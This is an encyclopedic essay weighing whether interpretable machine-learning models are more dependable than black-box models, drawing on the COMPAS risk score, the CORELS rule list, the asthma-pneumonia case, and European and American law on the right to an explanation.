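# Are interpretable models more dependable than black-box models?

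## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and predicts something about it, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, a scan shows a tumor, or the police will arrest a defendant again. In machine learning, a computer works out the rule from past cases with known outcomes. Some of these rules would fit on an index card. Others are deep neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and even their builders cannot follow how such a network gets from a scan to a diagnosis.

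Many researchers, regulators and users hold that people should rely more on a model whose reasoning they can read than on one that gives only a result. Advocates usually limit this claim to high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has written much of the case for it, focuses mainly on criminal justice and medicine in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) exempts advertising and tasks where a person can check the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on an image.

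### Five readings of the claim

People who say that interpretable models are more dependable may mean any of five things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Interpretable models fail less often. Testing this means comparing error rates, preferably in actual use.
- Their failures are easier to find. The evidence here is a count of faults: how many people find, and how soon, with the model's workings in front of them and without.
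- People rely on them more. Surveys can settle this, or records of how often users follow the advice. Nobody needs to know whether the advice was any good.
- People rely on them more appropriately, following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An experimenter has to know the right answer in every case and count the two kinds of case separately.
- Someone answers for their errors. Error rates matter little to this reading. It turns on whether a person who has lost out can learn the reason and contest it, and whether a court or regulator can trace the mistake to somebody.

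Evidence for one reading of the claim can count against another. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and doctors follow it in 70 of the 100, 62 where it is right and 8 where it is wrong. The hospital then adds explanations, and the doctors follow the model in 80 cases, 64 where it is right and 16 where it is wrong. They now rely on the model more, but their overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong, has doubled. A survey of how much the doctors liked the new system would not measure this increase.

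"Dependable" here means that a model gives correct results in the conditions of use, and that people can foresee or notice its failures. Those conditions often differ from the test conditions. For example, a hospital's cameras or patients may differ from those behind the training data, which researchers call distribution shift. A model may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unconnected with the task, such as a label printed on an X-ray. Inspecting how a model works may help with either problem, but isn't guaranteed to. The philosopher Thomas Grote argues that transparency is, strictly speaking, neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to maintain its performance on new data (Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*). Larger and more varied training data might achieve this without transparency, though Grote doubts that it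 would be enough in medicine, where datasets are small.

### Three rules and a secret score

One comparison turns up again and again in this debate. On one side is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts and jails use to score people for their risk of re-offending. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, and the maker is equivant, formerly Northpointe. On the other side is a model that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, derived from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will re-offend within two years, with arrest as the sign of it, and this is the whole of it:

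1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it by searching through a vast number of possible lists for the one with the lowest value of

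(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in the list).

The number λ sets the penalty for each rule in a list. At 0.005, the value used in the comparison with COMPAS, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error on past cases by at least half a percentage point. The program builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best score that any continuation could reach, and it drops the list if that score is worse than that of the best complete list so far. When nothing remains to try, the program has proved that no other list built from the same set of conditions scores better on the training data, though the proof does not extend to new defendants.

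Only testing can show how accurate a model is on new defendants. Angelino and colleagues split the Broward data into ten parts, learned rules from nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of re-offending. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point gap is too small to show that either is more accurate. Both models wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and both more often missed white defendants who went on to re-offend.

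The readable model matched the secret one in accuracy, as simple models often do on tables of meaningful facts like age and criminal record, but it was wrong about one person in three. If "dependable" means only "fails less often", the comparison doesn't support the claim. However, people can read the rules and challenge them. Anyone can see that the rules flag every man of 18 to 20 in the data, including those with no prior offenses, and that they make opposite predictions for a 23-year-old and a 24-year-old who each have two priors. Reading the rules doesn't narrow the racial gap, but it makes the source easier to trace, because the rules use only age, sex and prior offenses, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes, with an average of 4.4 against 2.6.

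The number of inputs COMPAS uses is disputed. Critics often describe it as a model with 130 or more inputs, and the questionnaire does have 137 questions. In *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to another critical study, equivant called this description highly misleading because most of the answers are used to assess a person's needs, while the risk assessment has six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept part of the correction and say the violence scale uses up to 26 of the 137 variables. The counts of six and up to 26 are probably compatible, since an input such as "history of violence" can combine several answers.

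The number of answers COMPAS uses affects one of the arguments against it. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all 130-item surveys will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 23% for 26 answers and 3% for the three facts that the rule list needs. The readable model still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the usual 130-item comparison suggests.

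The data also have a known error. ProPublica assembled them for a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports a processing mistake in the files on two-year recidivism, which casts some doubt on the accuracy figures for both models. The rules also had an advantage because they were derived from data from the same county as the test cases. Nobody is proposing to use the rules for sentencing, and Rudin, Wang and Coker say they do not recommend the model. They value it because outsiders can criticize it.

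### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

An interpretable model is one limited in form so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. It may be a short rule list, a points score, or a sum of curves that a reader can inspect one at a time. The suitable limit depends on the subject. A model that uses a table of facts about defendants is readable largely because it uses few of them. Rudin, Chen and colleagues note that this limit doesn't help with photographs, since an image classifier would be no easier to understand if it used only a handful of pixels.

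A black-box model is one whose workings users cannot follow, and Rudin separates two reasons for this. The model may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as deep neural networks generally are, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Rudin reads its documentation as showing that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. Northpointe has disclosed which variables enter each risk scale, but the weights remain proprietary, according to Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. The company maintains that every agency using the tool can see the full scoring, but defendants cannot. Publishing the model would solve that problem, whereas publishing a neural network would do little to make it understandable. The company now also sells a revised version, COMPAS-R, which equivant's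 *Risk Needs Assessments* page advertises as "point-additive" and "transparent".

Whether a model is readable therefore depends partly on who is reading. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines this formally. A model is interpretable to a given user if its output, translated into the user's terms, always matches the answer the user would work out from the input translated into those terms. On this definition, any model could in principle be interpretable to somebody, and interpretability comes in degrees. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

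The main alternative to a readable model is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a black box's prediction produced afterwards by a separate method. Grote gives a toy example: a model predicts kidney failure for a patient in intensive care, and the explanation attributes 25% of the prediction to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, whether or not it persuades anyone. An explanation can match the model's predictions without being faithful. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so a stand-in model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the black box never used race.

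### What "interpretable" can mean

The word "interpretable" covers several properties. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complains that authors routinely call their models interpretable without saying which property they mean. Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency and treats post-hoc explanation separately.

Simulatability, the strictest of the three, means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, number and step have a plain meaning by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. The CORELS list is one of the few models that do well on all three, since a reader can work through it mentally, each rule is in plain English,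 and the search ends with a proof of optimality.

A model's type therefore does not determine whether people can understand it. A rule list with thousands of rules, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Simple-looking weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk that adds up weighted factors, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, because the people most at risk may also be the most likely to get the vaccine. A reader who took a positive weight at face value would conclude that vaccines cause flu.

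Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that even a skilled user may not know about a system. Functional opacity is not knowing which rule the system follows overall. Structural opacity is not knowing how the program code carries out that rule. Run opacity is not knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with that machine and that data. Removing one kind of opacity may leave the others. The logic of the three rules above is fully visible, but a reader could not tell from them that a clerk had entered the wrong number of priors, or that the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases, even though it is a published risk score with only nine factors.

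### Trust and deserving it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, and trustworthiness is whether the model deserves that reliance. Writers on the subject easily confuse the two. Rudin, Chen and colleagues begin by calling it universally agreed that interpretability is a key element of trust, but they later state as a principle that interpretable models may just as well produce distrust. Such models, they write, "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself." This later statement is more careful and better, because someone who reads a model's rules and decides never to use them has still benefited from being able to read them.

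People can also distrust a model that has earned their trust. Creel notes that doctors have declined to use diagnostic aids shown to reduce error, and that one reason given is the lack of an explanation. Whether those doctors were unreasonable depends on what trust means. Lipton observes that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and interpretability adds nothing. But a doctor deciding whether to hand over control may also care which cases the model gets wrong. If it misdiagnoses patients whom any physician would have diagnosed correctly, that is a reason to keep a physician in charge, even if the model's average accuracy is excellent.

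People take three positions on the claim. The first is that readable models are preferable because people can find and correct their errors. The second is that institutions owe reasons to the people they judge, whatever the error rate. The third is that a model should be judged by its tested performance. This position is often called reliabilism, after the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say why. People who hold these positions disagree on five questions that evidence can help answer: whether readable models predict less accurately, whether explanations match what the model did, whether people prefer and trust explained predictions, whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions, and whether inspecting a model reveals faults that testing misses.

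## The case for models whose workings can be read

The main argument for readable models is that people can find and correct the mistakes in them. Rudin's version depends on what doctors, engineers and judges can do once they see how a model works, and doesn't require a readable model to be more accurate when it is first built.

Anyone who has an interpretable model's rule list or points score can see exactly how it produces each prediction. A hospital that buys a black box needs a second program to explain its predictions. Rudin argues that if the second program reproduced the black box's calculations perfectly, the hospital could use it alone. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong, and the staff cannot tell which. When a prediction looks odd, the staff have to troubleshoot both programs.

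Experts can also check a readable model before anyone uses it. They know things about their subject that are not in the data, and they can object to a rule that contradicts what they know. Their objections often reveal a fault in the data, which the builders correct before retraining the model. Rudin holds that reworking a model this way can improve accuracy more than switching algorithms would.

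Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine the score with the crime themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. A published list of inputs would be enough to tell them, but to decide how far to adjust the score, it helps to know how much each input counts. Rudin gives the example of a five-line points score, produced by a program named RiskSLIM, that predicts arrest within three years of release. Prior arrests and being 18 to 24 add points, and being 40 or older takes one away. Zero points means a risk of 26.9%, one point 50.0% and two points 73.1%. A judge who knows something that the form leaves out still has to decide how much it matters, but can compare it with a listed factor, such as being under 25.

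### Typing errors

Simple inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If a clerk gets each answer wrong with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with n answers contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99^130, which gives the earlier figure of 73%. For three answers, the chance is 3%.

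A mistake on a form doesn't always change the prediction. With the three-rule list from Broward County, entering six prior offenses instead of five for a 30-year-old man makes no difference, but entering four instead of three changes the prediction from no re-arrest to re-arrest. A single mistake probably matters more in a list of three facts than in a 130-item questionnaire, so comparing the share of forms with a mistake exaggerates the short list's advantage.

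A fairer way to compare the forms is to multiply the average number of mistakes on each by the chance that a mistake changes the outcome. The long form averages 1.3 mistakes and the short form 0.03, so the short form is safer unless a mistake on it is more than 43 times as likely to change the outcome as a mistake on the long one. If the real COMPAS scale uses 26 answers, that threshold falls to about nine times, and the short form's advantage is no longer obvious.

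Some mistakes can have serious consequences. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, cites Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner who lost a bid for parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Secrecy is the main obstacle to correcting such a mistake. If the company published the formula, a prisoner's lawyer could recompute the score in seconds, even if the formula were very long.

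### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the clearest example for this argument, a medical project from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers trained several kinds of model and compared them by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors.

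*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes another program, less accurate than the network, that produced if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors the team consulted regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

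So the rule described the records accurately, but using it to decide whom to treat as an outpatient would have been dangerous, because asthma patients could have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

The neural network had trained on the same data and had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The team could have retrained it without the asthma patients, removed the asthma field, or counted those patients as deaths in the training data. They still decided against using the network, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to recommend against admitting them, and nobody would have seen the rule. The team went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, even though these were less accurate. The logistic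 regression had the asthma problem too, as a negative weight, but anyone could change that weight to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. About 11% of the patients had died. This time they used a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

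g(probability of death) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how far one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that does the same for a pair of facts. The function g converts a probability into log odds, the scale on which these terms are added. The finished model has 46 curves and 10 heat maps. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843.

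The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with two others that nobody had recognized in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned such patterns too. If so, the team was right to worry about what else it had learned, and fixing only the asthma problem would have left other patients at risk.

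The new model is easy to edit. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so an editor can delete one without changing the model's average prediction much, or redraw it by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthma patients an average risk, and calls it conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. The edit would probably lower the model's measured accuracy on the hospital records, because the asthma patients in those records died less often.

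Caruana warns that leaving asthma out of the data does not solve the problem, likely because a model trained without it can use correlated facts, such as wheezing, as substitutes. Deleting the asthma curve after training leaves the other curves unchanged. For some purposes, the pattern should stay. An insurance company forecasting deaths, for example, should keep it because it makes the forecast more accurate. To decide whether to keep the pattern, someone has to see it and know what the model is for.

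Nobody knows how much harm the team avoided, because no hospital used the network and doctors might have overruled a recommendation to send an asthma patient home. A hospital could also compromise by training a readable model to look for faults in the data, then using a repaired black box for the predictions. The team rejected the network because a more accurate model may have learned harmful patterns that the readable one missed. That concern is weaker when the readable model is just as accurate, but then the hospital gains little from using the black box.

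### Manholes in New York

Rudin came to this view through work for Con Edison, New York City's power company. The city's manholes occasionally catch fire or explode, usually because the insulation on old cables has broken down, and the company wanted to know which manholes to deal with first. The data included dispatchers' shorthand notes from past emergencies and cable records from the nineteenth century. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex methods did no better than logistic regression on these data.

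In the Stats + Stories interview *Rage Against the Machine Learning*, Rudin recalls telling the company's engineers that the model relied on the number of neutral cables in a manhole. They replied that something had to be wrong, though they didn't know what, because neutral cables carry no current and shouldn't predict anything. Some months later, the researchers found that they had misunderstood an important feature of the data, which had created a false association. Correcting this gave them a much better model.

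The researchers then tested their ranking on data they had not used to build it. If Con Edison had acted on the top 10% of the list, it could have cut manhole events in the test period by up to 44%, according to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), a report of a lecture by Rudin. The company was already using the rankings to help prioritize repairs when Rudin described the method in *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (2010). Rudin, Waltz and colleagues say in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* that engineers could troubleshoot the model and suggest extensions because its inputs were meaningful to them.

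The case supports the claim that readable models can become more accurate through criticism. But the story of the neutral cables comes from the recollection of one of the claim's main advocates, and no second team tried the same job with a black box. Knowing that the model relied on neutral cables was also enough for the engineers to object. Analysts can estimate which inputs a black box relies on, and an accurate estimate would presumably have drawn the same objection.

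### Simple models and readable deep networks

Pneumonia and manhole records are tables of named variables, but much of medicine depends on images, which require a different idea of a readable model. Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, which means a simple model such as a regression or a small decision tree, from moderate interpretability, which usually means a deep network with more readable components built in.

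Some strongly interpretable models are in routine use. One is 2HELPS2B, which Rudin's team developed to help doctors prevent brain damage in critically ill patients. It is a points score that uses measurements of brain activity to detect seizures. Doctors can remember the whole score from its name, and AIhub described it in 2022 as widely used. Wide use is good evidence that doctors find the score practical, but it doesn't alone show that the score makes fewer mistakes than a more complicated model would.

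Simple models also have a statistical argument in their favor, which Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, set out. Suppose a program chooses a model from a fixed family of N candidates after seeing n training cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model it chooses,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million candidates, 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.03, so the model's expected error on new cases is at most three percentage points above its training error. A larger family of candidates weakens this guarantee, so restricting the model has a real advantage. But that advantage comes from the number of candidates, and a million unreadable models would have the same guarantee. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the training cases, which a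 hospital cannot assume when it adopts a model from elsewhere.

Grote doubts that simple models can replace deep networks for images, since deep networks were behind all the breakthroughs in diagnosing disease from images at the level of medical experts. His example of the moderate kind is a network that Alina Jade Barnett, Rudin and others published in 2021, which judges whether a lesion on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of the lesions on some of the training images, and the network learned prototypes, or typical examples of such edges, from these. The training process penalized it for using irrelevant parts of an image. When the network is given a new mammogram, it highlights the region it is using, compares that region with its prototypes and bases its estimate on the resemblance. A radiologist can object that it has highlighted the wrong region or that the resemblance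 is poor.

The radiologists in the comparison had an AUC of 0.91, and the network was about seven points lower. Grote considers this close, but says it is unclear how the network compares with a deep network without such constraints, and whether it helps radiologists make fewer errors. Rudin is more confident, stating in slides that interpretable models for images can be as accurate as black boxes.

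Such a network is readable only in its last layers. A radiologist can see which prototype the network matched with an image, but cannot follow how the earlier layers turned millions of pixels into a measure of resemblance. Grote asks whether highlighting built into the last layers is any more faithful than highlighting added afterwards, and calls the line between the two blurry. If it is no more faithful, the moderate kind loses much of the advantage that Rudin claims for readable models over explained black boxes.

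Grote still prefers interpretable models for medicine. Grote would choose a model whose behavior is stable and well understood over one that performs superbly in some conditions but can go badly wrong in others, while granting that this preference may be a value judgment. The choice is this clear only if the interpretable model is more stable, which needs testing in each case.

### What readers miss

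Rudin sometimes claims more than these cases support. Rudin writes that a neural network's reliance on a label printed on X-rays "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. The pneumonia project suggests otherwise. The researchers in the 1990s had readable models, had doctors at their meetings, and were worried about patient safety, yet they caught the asthma pattern and missed the ones for chest pain and lung disease. Caruana's explanation is that the rule program happened to produce no rules about chest pain or heart disease. A readable model shows only what it has learned, which may reflect only a small part of what is wrong with the data.

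The problem is worse in larger models. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. It uses 3,956 facts about each patient and has more than 4,000 curves and heat maps, which they acknowledge is too many for experts to examine carefully. They suggest sorting them by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk, and they show the top six for three patients. This helps a doctor who is considering one patient, but a faulty curve that affects only a few people could easily go unexamined until one of them arrives at the hospital.

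An input's name can mislead readers about what its values mean. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, because the records use zero when the rate was not measured or was assumed to be normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A reader who saw the nearly flat curve over that range might conclude that a resting rate of 50 is as safe as one of 110, but the model has no data on either. In the method's favour, Caruana and colleagues discovered the strange coding because the curve looked odd to them.

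A model can also predict the wrong thing even if every line of it is sensible. In the Stats + Stories interview, Rudin describes a model that health-care providers used to offer extra services to patients with high predicted costs. Black patients had been getting cheaper care, so the model predicted low costs for them even when they were more severely ill. The fault was using cost as a measure of need, and a three-line points score for cost would have had the same problem. Rudin, however, presents this as a case of people not understanding what a model was predicting.

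Even when readers notice something strange, they may not know whether it is a mistake. The pneumonia model's risk curve jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artifact of the model, and they propose training on other samples to see whether it persists. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a similar jump, a 4.89% rise in the predicted chance of death between ages 86 and 87, and an edit that removes it by drawing a straight line from age 81 to age 87. The new curve looks more plausible, but whether it is more accurate depends on why the risk jumped, which readers can't learn from the curve.

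## The case from accountability to the people affected

Doctors and engineers read a model to find its faults, while the patient, borrower or prisoner whom it scores wants to know why the decision went against them, whether it rests on a mistake, and who has to put it right. Another argument for readable models is that an institution making an important decision about a person owes them reasons they can check and contest, and that somebody must answer for the decision if the reasons are bad. On this view, a low error rate does not justify withholding the reasons.

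### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares people judged by secret algorithms to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge for which the authorities arrest and execute him. Her real example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The model was complicated and secret, and the city used its ratings in deciding whom to fire. The teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

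Vredenburgh argues that these people lack "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to present their interests to an institution while it is making its rules, to plan their conduct to meet those rules, and to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. These abilities matter most where people cannot avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a court or a welfare office.

Vredenburgh sets two further conditions for an important interest to become a right: nothing else would protect the interest as well as explanations do, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden involved. The case of Kyle Behm supports the claim that the first condition is met. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw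 possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they would have learned nothing from the word "red". They would have needed to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

To keep the cost down, Vredenburgh asks for less than a full account of each decision. Institutions would have to state their rules in general terms, explain why those rules are appropriate, and tell people what conduct usually leads to the result they want. Free advisers, similar to welfare caseworkers, would help people use this information. An Australian program for detecting welfare fraud shows how much people can learn from a general rule. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicized this method, people could show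 that their notices were wrong without knowing anything else about how the program had handled their own case.

This argument doesn't usually require an interpretable model. Vredenburgh would let an institution make a decision with a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules that approximate the algorithm. The exception is high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to, where the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures if people have no chance to understand how to comply with them. Rudin would object to the approximate rules because they can match the algorithm's predictions while using different facts. Vredenburgh accepts that a false explanation is useless or harmful, so the two disagree largely about how often such explanations are false.

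Other philosophers doubt that the right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) make a narrower objection. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and the person can check it. But in some decisions, the people deciding have to discover the right criteria as they go, as a company might when hiring for a new kind of job. If the company could use only criteria that it can state and prove, it might have to ignore good evidence and choose a worse candidate. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases. Their objection is weaker for a risk score, which applies a fixed formula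 to everyone.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report showed his COMPAS risk scores as three bars on a chart, all high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The sentence was six years in prison and five years of supervision.

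Loomis argued that using the scores had violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept the formula secret, so he couldn't challenge its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that his report listed 21 questions about his criminal history with the answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts made the scores misleading, but he couldn't find out how much any answer counted toward them.

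The secrecy also kept the court from determining how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said that the model treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account, but the court ruled that the use of gender was acceptable in either case because it made the scores more accurate. This dispute could not have arisen with the three-rule list from Broward County, since the word "male" appears in its first rule.

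Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused without comment when Northpointe offered to file a brief about its product.

The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the company has withheld the weights, that some studies raise questions about racial disparity, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. On June 26, 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* page.

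Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. This is an awkward basis for allowing the scores, because a court has little reason to look at a score that changes nothing. When a score lengthens a sentence, the defendant loses some of his freedom because of a calculation that neither he nor the judge can examine.

A readable model might not have gotten Loomis a shorter sentence. He had 12 arrests, so the rule that flags anyone with more than three prior offenses would probably have flagged him. But his lawyer could have told the judge that the rule treats a man with four priors the same as a man with 40, and that it comes from Florida. The lack of a Wisconsin validation study was a separate fault, and publishing the formula wouldn't have fixed it.

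### What the law requires

European law gives people more protection than Loomis received. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

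Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit.

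The court held that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency must provide it in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the calculation is. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

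Rudin complained in 2018 that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" partly address this complaint, though they don't guarantee that companies' explanations will be faithful. Rudin also doubts the kind of explanation the court suggested, such as telling a loan applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and the lender's data may not show which change is small for her.

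The ruling also covers trade secrets. A company that wants to protect one must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges never saw the formula. The European procedure is slow, however. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but more than five years later CK was still trying to get her explanation.

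Article 22 applies only to "solely" automated decisions, but having an employee approve the result doesn't always exempt a company. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Court of Justice ruled on this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under the ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. The rule probably still doesn't cover a decision-maker who gives a score only a little weight.

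The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further in this respect. Its Article 86 covers decisions that organizations base on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare, even if a person makes the final choice. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define them, until as late as December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the proposal wouldn't postpone it directly, but the right may have little effect until the definition applies. The paper *An Uninterpretable Right* argues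 that such rights are reassuring but ultimately misleading because legal and machine reasoning are too different.

The United States has no general right of this kind, but it does have a rule for credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons, however complicated its model is. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. A typical reason is that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with the cards' limits. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the reasons must be the actual ones, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

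These laws require an explanation but not an interpretable model, so a company may use a black box if it can provide that explanation. Complying is easier with a readable model, but even that may need to be put in plainer terms. A statistician can fully understand a points score with 30 entries, but after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that simply sent it to a customer might still be breaking the law.

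### Rudin's two proposals

The stronger of Rudin's two proposals would bar the use of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when there is an interpretable model that performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as a form of false advertising. Companies would lose the income from licensing secret formulas, so Rudin suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. Universities and charitable foundations might also develop them. Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would do some good.

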